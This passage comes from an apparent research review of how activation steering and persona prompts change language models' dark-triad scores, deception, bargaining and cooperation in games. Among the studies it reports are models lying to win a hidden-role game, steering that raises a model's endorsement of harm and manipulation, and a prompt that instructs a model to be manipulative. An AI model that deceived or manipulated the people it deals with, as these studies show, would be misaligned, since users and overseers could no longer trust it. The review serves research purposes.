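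At 0.4, the contrast-chosen features raised the scenario score by 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale's range. Berg and Lulla report this as an effect size of d = 10.62. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, but in a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it reflects how much one model's score varied when it answered the same 12 questions five times, which was only 0.05 to 0.09 points. Because this variation is so small, even the label-chosen features' drop of 0.05 points has a d of −1.55.

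The effect was stable across repeated runs and nearly as large at a lower temperature, but these runs can't establish whether it would hold for other scenarios. Four of the 12 scenarios account for about three-quarters of the increase: reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, letting a useful misunderstanding continue, claiming credit for the team's work, and retaliating after an insult.

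The comparison between the two sets of features also isn't quite fair. Berg and Lulla tried several numbers of contrast-chosen features and several coefficients on the same questionnaire and scenarios, and kept the best combination that still gave readable answers. They used the same coefficient for the label-chosen features instead of tuning it separately.

### Self-description and behaviour

Steering with features chosen by their labels made the model describe itself as darker but didn't raise its scenario score. Berg and Lulla conclude that steering with such features may change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior.

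This is plausible because a feature labelled "Narcissistic" may only track text about narcissism. Adding it could make the model more likely to agree with boastful statements about itself without making it more likely to betray a colleague. The features chosen by contrast came from comparing whole answers in which the model defended exploiting people with whole answers in which it defended treating them well. When the answers only said "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree", the contrast produced nothing useful. Chojnacki's "trust" feature, which barely affected play in the prisoner's dilemma, may be a similar case.

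However, the results on the moral dilemmas contradict the claim that label-chosen features change only self-description. These features raised endorsement of harm from 20% to 46% and 56%, slightly more overall than the contrast-chosen features did. Berg and Lulla leave the dilemmas out when they describe the difference between the two methods as consistent across instruments.

The scenarios are also closer to self-report than the word "behaviour" suggests. The system prompt described the task as a personality questionnaire and required a single-digit answer. The model couldn't reason first, and nobody responded to its choices. So the study mostly compares the model's general statements about itself with its statements about what it would do in a particular situation.

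Language models' self-reported personality traits can differ from their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and several behavioural tasks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from human research, close to the 50% expected by chance. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no measurable effect on how often they gave in to the user.

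A high dark-triad score on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about how a model would play a game. The scenario scores are somewhat better evidence because each scenario describes a concrete choice, but the scenarios don't include an opponent or a payoff.

### How easily a prompt moves the scores

Dark-triad scores also depend heavily on what the prompt implies the test is for. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, on about 1,000 everyday situations for each dark trait. Each situation came with four responses, two of which expressed the trait, and a model's score was the percentage of its answers that expressed the trait.

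For the baseline, Popa and colleagues told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. They then changed only the stated purpose of the test. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when the test was part of an application to a psychological treatment centre, and most scored higher when it was for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees. Psychopathy scores were less predictable, and some fell even when the context seemed to reward the trait. Court evaluations generally had smaller and less consistent effects than job applications.

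These prompts didn't tell the models how to answer, but in a further experiment, Popa and colleagues told them to "project a ruthless strategic profile" for the leadership job. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Psychopathy scores also rose sharply in several, but the increases varied more.

A simpler explanation than "faking" is that the models followed the instruction, which comes very close to describing Machiavellianism. "Faking" implies that they were hiding a true personality. The baseline also depends on a prompt, so it isn't a neutral measure of a model's personality.

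GPT-4.1's scores warrant extra caution because between 37.4% and 61.1% of its responses were missing or filtered out, particularly when the explicit prompt told it to simulate severe psychological impairment for a court. Dark-triad traits rose especially strongly in the remaining responses, but the missing ones could have been quite different.

These results make the Machiavellian prompt's near-maximum scores in Berg and Lulla's study unsurprising. The prompt explicitly told Llama to be manipulative, and its answers matched that instruction. Steering adds no such instruction, but the contrast-chosen features came from the model playing a dark persona, so they could partly represent playing a villain. Those features might be enough to change the model's moves in a game, but the change might not persist in situations that don't resemble a villain's role.

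### Separate mechanisms or one big push?

Berg and Lulla also tested each contrast-chosen feature alone with a coefficient of 0.4.

| Feature added | Scenario score | Increase | Harm endorsed, trivial benefit | Harm endorsed, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 0.19 | 30% | 36% |
| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | 0.34 | 20% | 30% |
| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | 0.32 | 36% | 50% |
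| All three | 2.15 | 0.77 | 48% | 50% |

The combined effect on the scenarios is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which is 0.85. The paper describes it as larger than the sum and calls this synergy.

A few individual scenarios fit Berg and Lulla's claim better. The model became much more willing to retaliate after an insult, or to let a useful misunderstanding continue, only when all three features were active. But adding three features also pushes the activations further than adding one, by about 73% if the features are perpendicular and equally long. One feature with a larger coefficient might have had the same effect, but they didn't test that.

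They also argue that the features control different kinds of antisocial behaviour. "Acting without consequences" made the model more aggressive and more willing to ignore bullying, while "Manipulation and control" affected exploitation but not aggression or callousness. Each category contains only two or three scenarios, so this pattern needs testing on many more.

Negative steering is a bigger problem for Berg and Lulla's interpretation. The model endorsed harm about twice as often when they subtracted a dark direction as it did without steering, though subtraction should have made it less willing to cause harm. Narcissism also rose by around 0.4 points whether they added or subtracted the features. Machiavellianism and psychopathy did fall a little with negative steering, so the direction has some meaning, but moving along it doesn't consistently make the model better or worse.

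At full strength, steering in either direction raised harm endorsement with every set of features, which suggests that part of the increase comes from disturbing the model in general. The percentages are also sensitive to small changes in score, because Berg and Lulla counted a 4 or 5 as endorsing harm. Of the ten underlying situations, five never reached 4, two reached it without steering, and positive steering raised the other three to exactly 4.

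Berg and Lulla don't report steering with random features of the same size, which would have shown how much of this was general disturbance. Disturbance is a less convincing explanation for the scenario scores, since neither negative steering nor the label-chosen features raised them.

### Callousness and empathy

People high in dark-triad traits often understand other people's emotions without sharing them. Psychologists call the understanding cognitive empathy and the sharing affective empathy. Berg and Lulla argue that their steered model shows the same combination.

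| Score (1–5) | No steering | Contrast-chosen, 0.4 | Label-chosen, 0.4 | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Caring about others | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 4.42 |

The contrast-chosen features roughly doubled callousness, and the model described itself as less caring. Its cognitive empathy fell by 0.42 points, although the abstract says it stayed intact. By the study's own measure, that drop is a d of about −10, nearly as large as the headline effect on the scenarios. But it is much smaller than the rise in callousness, so Berg and Lulla's description elsewhere of cognitive empathy as "mostly intact" is fairer. The Machiavellian prompt fits the human pattern better, because it raised cognitive empathy while raising callousness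 to the maximum.

These are also answers to a questionnaire, in which the model rated its own ability to recognise emotions without being tested on it. For strategic play, a test of whether the model can predict when an opponent will feel cheated would be more useful.

An earlier study with some of the same questions suggests that strengthening a model's dark-triad traits doesn't always lower its cognitive empathy. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, including the same Llama, to give the most extreme answers on dark-triad questionnaires, in some cases using only 36 training items. On average, training for Machiavellianism left cognitive empathy almost unchanged, moving it from 3.62 to 3.63, and training for narcissism raised it to 4.16.

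The results from the fine-tuned models also support the idea of a common dark core. Training on any one trait raised the scores for all three. Machiavellianism always ended up highest, but it was already slightly highest before training. Roshni Lulla worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

### Did deception really stay the same?

Berg and Lulla's most surprising claim is that steering left deception unchanged. They base it on the sender-receiver task and two of their 12 scenarios.

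In a sender-receiver task, only the sender sees what two options pay. The sender tells the receiver which option is better for the receiver, who is expected to trust the message. If option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $10, while option B pays the sender $10 and the receiver $5, the sender can profit by lying and recommending B. Other rounds test whether the sender tells the truth when doing so helps the receiver and costs the sender little or nothing.

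The model gave the same answers on the task in every condition, including with the Machiavellian prompt. That prompt was an instruction to manipulate others, and it raised nearly every other dark score close to the maximum, so the unchanged answers suggest that the task wasn't measuring deception.

Berg and Lulla's checks make this more likely. When they swapped which message recommended which option, the model changed its numerical answer, so it was reading the messages. But it still recommended option B when they swapped the payoffs, so it can't have been choosing between honesty and profit. When it could explain its choice, it sometimes wrote that the outcome was better for it, even though both options paid it the same.

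Fine-tuning can change answers on this task. Lulla and colleagues found that general dark-triad fine-tuning raised the average number of profitable lies from 1.03 to 1.44 out of 3, and fine-tuning for narcissism raised it to 1.62. But random answers would average 1.5, and the fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions, so some of the increase may reflect less reliable answers rather than more strategic lying. The averages also cover all seven models, so they don't show whether Llama's answers changed.

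The two deception scenarios, letting a colleague take the blame for something and hiding a defect from a car buyer, are better evidence. Both scored 1.00, the minimum, with and without steering. Both can score higher, because the Machiavellian prompt averaged 4.83 over 12 scenarios, or 58 of 60 possible points, so each must have scored at least 3 with that prompt. The low starting point doesn't fully explain the null result, since steering with "Acting without consequences" raised the bullying scenario from 1.00 to 2.00.

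But two scenarios are very few, and some of the others also involve deception. Berg and Lulla classify letting a beneficial misunderstanding continue as exploitation and taking credit for a team's work as grandiosity. Steering substantially increased both. In the moral dilemmas, the steered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. It is hard to see why hiding a disease should count as harm but hiding a car defect as deception. The safest conclusion is that steering didn't affect two particular kinds of dishonesty.

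Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has specifically hardened the model against deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers put 38 models in a hidden-role game where admitting their role would probably make them lose. Every model lied at least once, including unsteered Llama 3.3 70B, so safety training hadn't stopped Llama from lying to win. The lies continued when the researchers turned features with deception-related labels fully up or down, although a banana-labelled feature did control whether the model mentioned bananas. Some models played as few as two games, so this evidence is only preliminary.

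Activation steering with other vectors can reduce deception. Ong and colleagues' agreeableness vector almost eliminated lying in the prisoner's dilemma, although that may have been because the model cooperated more. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) found an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B by contrasting truthful and evasive answers about the model's own mistakes. They report that steering with it also suppressed deception in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors try to keep other players from identifying them.

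Berg and Lulla's result therefore applies only to three features, not to deception in Llama as a whole. Steering toward honesty might also reduce lying even if steering the opposite way doesn't produce skilful lies, because lying well requires keeping track of what the other players know.

### Dark-triad steering against an opponent

No published study seems to have tested a dark-triad or "evil" direction in a game against an opponent. Sun and Zhang used much the same method that produced the original "evil" vector, but in games they tested only altruism, forgiveness and expectations about other players. The closest result for an antisocial direction comes from Zhang and colleagues, who made Llama invest and contribute less by reversing a generosity vector. Keeping more money is selfish, but it doesn't require the manipulation that distinguishes Machiavellianism from greed.

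Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, put malicious players into games, but created those players with prompts. Groups of three played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken (in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players), talking before they chose whether to cooperate. Chang and colleagues measured an ordinary player's traits before and after the game.

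| Change in Llama-3.3-70B's score, in percentage points | All three players ordinary | One benevolent and one malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 |
| Psychopathy | +17 | +35 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed in the same direction, gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B became less Machiavellian. In some models, then, a few rounds of play can raise dark-triad scores substantially without any change to the model's internals. Researchers who steer a player and measure its traits only after the game could mistake this increase for an effect of the vector. To rule this out, they would need to measure traits before the first round as well and include an unsteered player facing the same opponents.

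Human data suggest one way to test whether a direction represents Machiavellianism. In Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis, people higher in the trait gave less in dictator games, but the trait barely predicted how people responded to offers in ultimatum games. Steering with a direction that represents a similar trait should therefore make a model give less as a dictator while barely changing which ultimatum offers it accepts. If both changed by about the same amount, general disruption of the model's behavior or simple greed would be a likelier explanation.

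## Does steering change how an agent negotiates?

An agent negotiates in ordinary language. A buyer who writes "Would you consider $40? Thanks for your time" makes the same offer as one who writes "I want it for $40". Steering could therefore make an agent sound far more cooperative while it pays the same price, so a study of negotiation has to measure the wording and the deal separately.

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B while it played a buyer bargaining for second-hand goods. The buyer became much more polite, but the evidence that it got different deals is weak.

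### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

Chebrolu and colleagues chose which layer to steer using attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation contributes to a particular output. Other groups often steer at several layers and compare the results. For the patching, Chebrolu's team wrote pairs of short, unfinished dialogues. In one dialogue, a person offers $40 and the reply begins "That's", with "unreasonable" as the expected next word. The other dialogue in the pair changes some key terms so that the expected word is "reasonable". A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. The difference between the two words' logits shows which word the model is more likely to produce, and by how much.

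Activation patching, which Zhang and colleagues used in the dictator game, would mean copying activations from one dialogue to the other in a new run for every layer and token. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{aligned}} - a_{\text{misaligned}}) \times \frac{\partial\,(\text{logit difference})}{\partial a}$$

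Suppose one number in the activations is 3 in the first dialogue and 1 in the second, and the gradient is 0.5. Copying the 3 into the second dialogue should then change the logit difference by about (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. This estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, so it is less reliable for large changes.

For negotiation, this method selected an unusually early layer, layer 2 of Llama's 32, from only four pairs of counter-offer dialogues. If early layers mainly handle the surface form of text, as Courtis and Hu suggest, a vector added at layer 2 is more likely to change an agent's phrasing than its bargaining strategy.

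### An empathy vector and a bargaining vector

The paper by Chebrolu and colleagues is mostly about emotional expression. They computed an empathy direction as the difference between the mean activations for two sets of texts, one offering support ("That sounds really tough") and one responding coolly ("Let us look at it rationally"). They wrote one pair themselves and had GPT-4 generate at least ten more examples of each kind. They added the resulting vector at layer 2, over the last 15 tokens of the prompt.

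In single replies to text-message conversations, this vector slightly increased emotional and first-person language. Over longer conversations, nearly all the differences from the unsteered model disappeared.

The negotiation experiments used a different vector, built the same way but meant to encourage counter-offers. They therefore don't show how empathy affects bargaining, although the paper's title and abstract could easily give the impression that they do.

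The conversations came from CraigslistBargain, a collection of dialogues where people haggle over advertised goods. Chebrolu and colleagues kept dialogues where the seller had already lowered the price at least once, and had two models continue them after the buyer's next message. Llama played the buyer and Mistral-7B-Instruct played the seller. In the single-turn version, the buyer sent one message before the seller accepted or refused. In the multi-turn version, which used 515 dialogues, the buyer sent two.

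### A much politer buyer

A software classifier checked the buyer's messages for six markers of politeness or impoliteness. The table gives the percentages for the multi-turn version, broken down by which of the buyer's two messages the researchers steered.

| Marker | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Cramér's V, neither vs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18% | 39% | 44% | 51% | 0.34 |
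| Apologies | 10% | 19% | 28% | 36% | 0.31 |
| Indirect requests | 12% | 26% | 39% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Hedges ("maybe", "I guess") | 25% | 34% | 43% | 48% | 0.24 |
| Direct demands | 47% | 35% | 26% | 21% | 0.27 |
| Dismissive remarks | 22% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 0.19 |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Here the variables are whether the researchers steered the buyer and whether the marker appeared. For two groups of equal size, with percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average of $\bar{p}$,

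$$V = \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})}}$$

For apologies, the difference is 26 points and the average is 23%, so V is 0.26 / (2√(0.23 × 0.77)) = 0.31. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Steering therefore had a medium effect on gratitude, apologies and indirect requests, and a small effect on the other three markers. The effects were similar in the single-turn version, at 0.31 for gratitude, 0.28 for apologies and 0.30 for indirect requests.

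According to the paper's procedure, Llama was the only steered model, and the four multi-turn conditions refer to its first and second messages. Some table captions instead describe the conditions as steering neither agent, one or both, and include the claim that each agent's behaviour follows its own steering and not its partner's. The experiment can't show whether steering one side affects the other, because the seller was never steered.

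Steering the second message alone had nearly the same effect as steering both, and none of the six markers differed significantly between those two conditions. Steering only the first message had a smaller effect, and these percentages don't show whether any of the politeness carried over after the steering stopped.

### Localised steering, global steering and a prompt

Chebrolu and colleagues call their method localised because they use attribution patching to choose where to add the vector. In single-turn tests, they compared it with global steering, which adds the vector without that guidance, and with a prompt describing "a strategic and skilled negotiator" who should get the lowest possible price while staying polite.

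| Marker | Unsteered | Prompt | Global steering | Localised steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| Apologies | 8% | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| Hedges | 22% | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Direct demands | 48% | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| Dismissive remarks | 23% | 12% | 11% | 9% |

Global steering differed significantly from the prompt on only two of the six markers, indirect requests and direct demands. Localised steering differed from the prompt on those two and on apologies. Compared with global steering, localised steering significantly increased only hedges and apologies.

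So most of the change in style doesn't depend on localisation. It is also unclear how local the method was in these experiments. The paper generally describes steering the last few tokens, but its summary of the settings lists all tokens for negotiation. If the summary is right, attribution patching mainly contributed the choice of layer.

### Did the deals change?

The paper gives contradictory answers. It claims in the results section that steering "does more than nudge surface wording" and helps the buyer make better deals. But it says in the caption to its main multi-turn results that steering changed the buyer's style "without altering whether agreements are reached or price outcomes".

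The figures mostly support the caption. In the table below, a positive price score means the buyer paid less than the human buyer in the original dialogue. The last column compares localised steering with no steering, after correction for the large number of tests. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Outcome | Unsteered | Prompt | Localised steering | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
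| Agreement, single-turn | 3.50 | 4.08 | 4.20 | 0.933 |
| Price score, single-turn | −0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.021 |
| Agreement, multi-turn | 4.80 | 4.08 | 6.64 | 0.694 |
| Price score, multi-turn | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.593 |

Steering never significantly changed whether the agents reached an agreement. It significantly changed the price in only one case, when the buyer sent a single message, and even there localised steering was not significantly better than the prompt. The paper doesn't report how far the buyer raised its offers, so we can't tell whether steering made the buyer concede more or less during the negotiation.

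It is also unclear whether the one significant price effect is trivial or astonishingly large, because Chebrolu and colleagues define the price score as a percentage change but give no unit in their tables. If the scores are percentages, then for an item that the human buyer got for $100, the unsteered model paid $100.31 and the steered model paid $99.48. If they are proportions, the unsteered model paid $131 and the steered model paid $48.

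The agreement figures have a similar problem. They range from 3.50 to 6.64, but the share of negotiations that end in a deal should lie between 0 and 1, as it does in the paper's tuning experiments (0.41 to 0.78). If the figures are percentages, at most about 25 of the 515 multi-turn negotiations ended in a deal without steering and 34 with it. The price score counts only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it would then be based on very few cases. Steering could also change the average price just by changing which items the models agreed on.

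Another complication is that Mistral, as the seller, was prompted to consider a lower price if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons, and to stay firm if the buyer was rude. A politer buyer should do better against that seller, whatever strategy the buyer uses. If the single-turn improvement is real, the seller's instructions may explain it, and it might disappear against a seller that ignores politeness.

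But the results don't rule out an effect of steering on prices. Telling the buyer to get the lowest possible price made no significant difference to the multi-turn score, which was 0.40 with the prompt and 0.25 without it. If even a direct instruction has no detectable effect on the price, this may be a poor test of what steering can do. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised offers in the ultimatum game, so a vector can change offers in at least one simple form of bargaining.

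### Prompted personas and prices

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, found that persona prompts clearly changed the price in a simpler task. A seller has an item that cost 40 units to produce, and a buyer is willing to pay up to 60. Any price in between benefits both, so they are bargaining over how to divide 20 units. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played 1,737 games with seven personas, one of them a control with no particular personality. The seller "won" if the final price was above 50, and the buyer "won" if it was below 50.

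| Persona | Average price as seller | Wins as seller | Average price as buyer | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 65% | 46.38 | 63% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 64% | 47.04 | 62% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 51% | 49.04 | 55% |
| Control | 47.54 | 33% | 50.99 | 48% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 44% | 46.74 | 61% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 16% | 52.39 | 42% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 15% | 52.33 | 44% |

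A seller with no persona got about 38% of the 20 units on average, while a competitive seller got 80% and an altruistic one got 18%. The buyer's persona mattered about half as much. The gap between the best and worst personas was 6 units for buyers and 12 for sellers.

Most deals were one-sided, which the overall average prices don't show. When the buyer won, the average price was 41.35, barely above the seller's cost. When the seller won, it was 59.53, almost the most the buyer would pay. The personas therefore affected prices largely by changing how often each side won. If the average prices for buyer wins and seller wins were the same across personas, the difference in win rates would still produce about 70% of the price gap between competitive and altruistic sellers.

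The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the persona. Averaged over all personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold at 55.05 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 40.07. Jeon and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides each predicted price into contributions from the players and their personas. By that measure, personas moved prices almost twice as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4 Turbo.

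Besides describing a personality, though, these prompts tell the agent how to bargain. One published example tells a competitive buyer to push aggressively and spend as little as possible. Another tells a desperate seller to beg and plead "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency), even though a seller wants a higher price. If other desperate sellers got the same wording, it could explain why desperation helped buyers so much but left the average selling price unchanged. The results show that bargaining instructions change prices, but not how much a personality description would change them by itself.

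These results also can't show whether personas changed the number of deals, because Jeon and colleagues count failed negotiations as draws and appear to count agreements at exactly 50 as draws too.

An earlier student project, *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), does report agreement rates. *AgreeMate* gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model aggressive, fair or passive personalities in 30 Craigslist scenarios. An aggressive buyer and a fair seller agreed most often (85%), and two passive players agreed least often (64%). Aggressive buyers also tended to get better prices. But with 30 negotiations per pairing, the highest and lowest rates differ by only about six deals, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

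### Warmth, dominance and what there is to bargain over

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes placing agents on two continuous scales, warmth and dominance, instead of using coarse labels such as "aggressive" and "fair". Warmth covers attention to the other party and the relationship, while dominance means pressing one's own interests. An agent might be set to 50 out of 100 on each. Researchers could then have thousands of agents bargain at different combinations and map how each combination affects the agent's own gains, the joint gains and the other side's satisfaction. The paper is a research agenda and reports no new negotiation results.

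Vaccaro and Curhan suggest setting these levels by prompting, examples, fine-tuning or changes to the model's architecture. Activation steering is another obvious candidate, since its coefficient is already continuous. They acknowledge that going from 60 to 70 on such a scale may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80, and steering wouldn't remove that problem.

The warmth and dominance scales would also have to move independently. According to many negotiation theories, negotiators should be high on both, which people find hard to sustain. Chebrolu and colleagues' vector more than doubled gratitude but cut direct demands by more than half, so it may have raised warmth and lowered dominance together. Adding a second vector for dominance might offset that drop, but Zeng and colleagues found that combining two trait vectors often weakened one or both traits.

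Studies of human negotiators suggest that the effect of warmth depends on what the parties can trade. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Jeong, Minson, Yeomans and Gino in which communicating warmly led to worse financial results when the parties were dividing a fixed amount. They also cite Barry and Friedman's finding that agreeableness was a disadvantage in that kind of bargaining, but not when the parties could find terms that benefited both.

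In the Craigslist and buy-and-sell tasks, price is the only issue, so any gain for the buyer is an equal loss for the seller. Suppose the two sides also had to settle a delivery date, and early delivery was worth $30 to the buyer but cost the seller $10. Agreeing on early delivery would make them $20 better off in total, but they would have to discover that the trade was possible. A warmer agent might be more willing to ask about the other side's needs or reveal its own. Testing a warmth vector on such a task and recording the terms of each deal would show whether politer language ever leads to a better agreement for both sides.

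## Is steering more reliable than a persona prompt?

Persona prompts usually change a model's output more than steering does, while steering gives finer control over the size of the change. Neither method has proved more reliable overall, because no study discussed here puts both through the same tests. A reliable method would pass six of them:

- Choices move in the intended direction.
- A stronger setting has a larger effect (a graded dose-response).
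- Repeated runs of the same game give similar results.
- Rewording the prompt barely changes the effect.
- The effect lasts over many rounds, including against a hostile opponent.
- The effect carries over to new games.

### Prompted agreeableness in the prisoner's dilemma

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested persona prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The "steering" in the title refers only to changes in the prompt. Each model first filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The models' self-rated agreeableness averaged 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for humans.

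The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programs, with 100 games per opponent. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each and mutual defection 1 point each, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player nothing. These payoffs give an index of conflict of 0.4, the same as in the game Ong and colleagues used for steering. The persona prompt listed the five trait scores as numbers, either the model's own averages or the same averages with one score replaced by 1 or 5.

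Setting agreeableness to 1 in the persona prompt cut cooperation to 0% against every opponent in both GPT-4o and GPT-5, with each model defecting all 5,000 times. No steering result in the prisoner's dilemma was as consistent, but constant defection was a poor strategy against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which never cooperates again after one defection. In a ten-round game, it earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points against either of them. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and GPT-5 often played this way without a persona prompt.

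Setting agreeableness to 5 raised cooperation less than setting it to 1 lowered it, partly because the scores began near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's agreeableness rose by 0.73 points when the prompt set it to 5 and fell by 3.27 when the prompt set it to 1. The other traits had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, setting conscientiousness to 1 made GPT-3.5-turbo cooperate less with an opponent that always defected but made GPT-4o cooperate more.

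Even telling the models their own questionnaire scores made them more cooperative. This suggests that the scores didn't reflect how the models already played, because repeating accurate scores to them should have changed nothing.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't just matching "agreeable" to "cooperate", because they adapted to their opponents. This is a good argument for the conditions in which the models did adapt. But with agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played the same way against every opponent, as they would if they were simply complying with the prompt.

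### When the model's habits outweigh the persona

Personas made less difference in a second prompting study. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave four open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters 20 characters with short backstories. One was a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and another was a history student who refuses to exploit anyone. They told the opponent, GPT-4.1 mini, to chat naturally but gave it no instructions about strategy. In each round, both players spoke once and then chose "split" or "steal", with the same payoffs as in Sakai and colleagues' game.

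Each character played one 15-round session per model at each of two temperatures, for 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds in total. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The characters exploited the opponent more often than it exploited them, so they must have split in about 74% to 80% of rounds.

Phi4 and Ministral 3 chose to split in every round of most sessions, although nine of the 20 characters were low in agreeableness. The two Gemma models varied their play more. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that such strong defaults make it hard to isolate the effect of a persona.

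They also sorted the characters into five groups by personality. The prosocial and principled groups cooperated most. The "analytical" group had the least mutual splitting and exploited the opponent more than those two groups did. It contained only a detached analyst and a risk-taker, neither of whom had a selfish backstory. The whole group had only 16 sessions, so this result could easily be due to something peculiar to those two descriptions.

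### A new self-description without new behaviour

Prompts can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues wrote agreeable personas in three prompt styles and tested how well a model's answers revealed whether the persona was in its prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 36 (a log-odds coefficient of 3.6 to 4.4). The same increase in how often the model gave in to a user's opinion multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. The effect at the upper end of that range may be real, but it is small.

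They repeated the test with a persona high in self-control and a card game that measures risk-taking. The persona again changed the questionnaire scores, but its effect on risk-taking was close to zero and not significant for any prompt style. The persona also raised self-reported conscientiousness more than it raised self-reported self-control.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models with personas in the prompt answered related Big Five questions about as consistently as people do, but their scores correlated with behaviour at only about .06 to .07. The consistency of the answers rules out noisy questionnaires as the explanation for the weak correlation.

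These results are compatible with Sakai and colleagues' large effects if prompts mainly change behaviour that the persona obviously calls for. Agreeableness is much more closely linked to cooperating than to abandoning a moral judgement. If so, a persona prompt should work best when one of the game's options sounds like the persona, and worst when the relevant choice is subtle.

### A general comparison: AxBench

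The largest direct comparison of the two methods has nothing to do with games. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

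$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. A vector therefore can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about bridges. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths and kept the best one for each concept. For prompting, another LLM wrote an instruction for each concept.

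They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Control (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
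| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The persona prompt scored almost four times as high as mean-difference steering, the method behind persona vectors. Its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 1.07, than on the 2-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 0.71. Mean-difference steering averaged 0.24 on both.

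Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, their autoencoders scored close to LoRA. But LoRA scored well below the prompt in the original results, so the improved autoencoders still trail the prompt.

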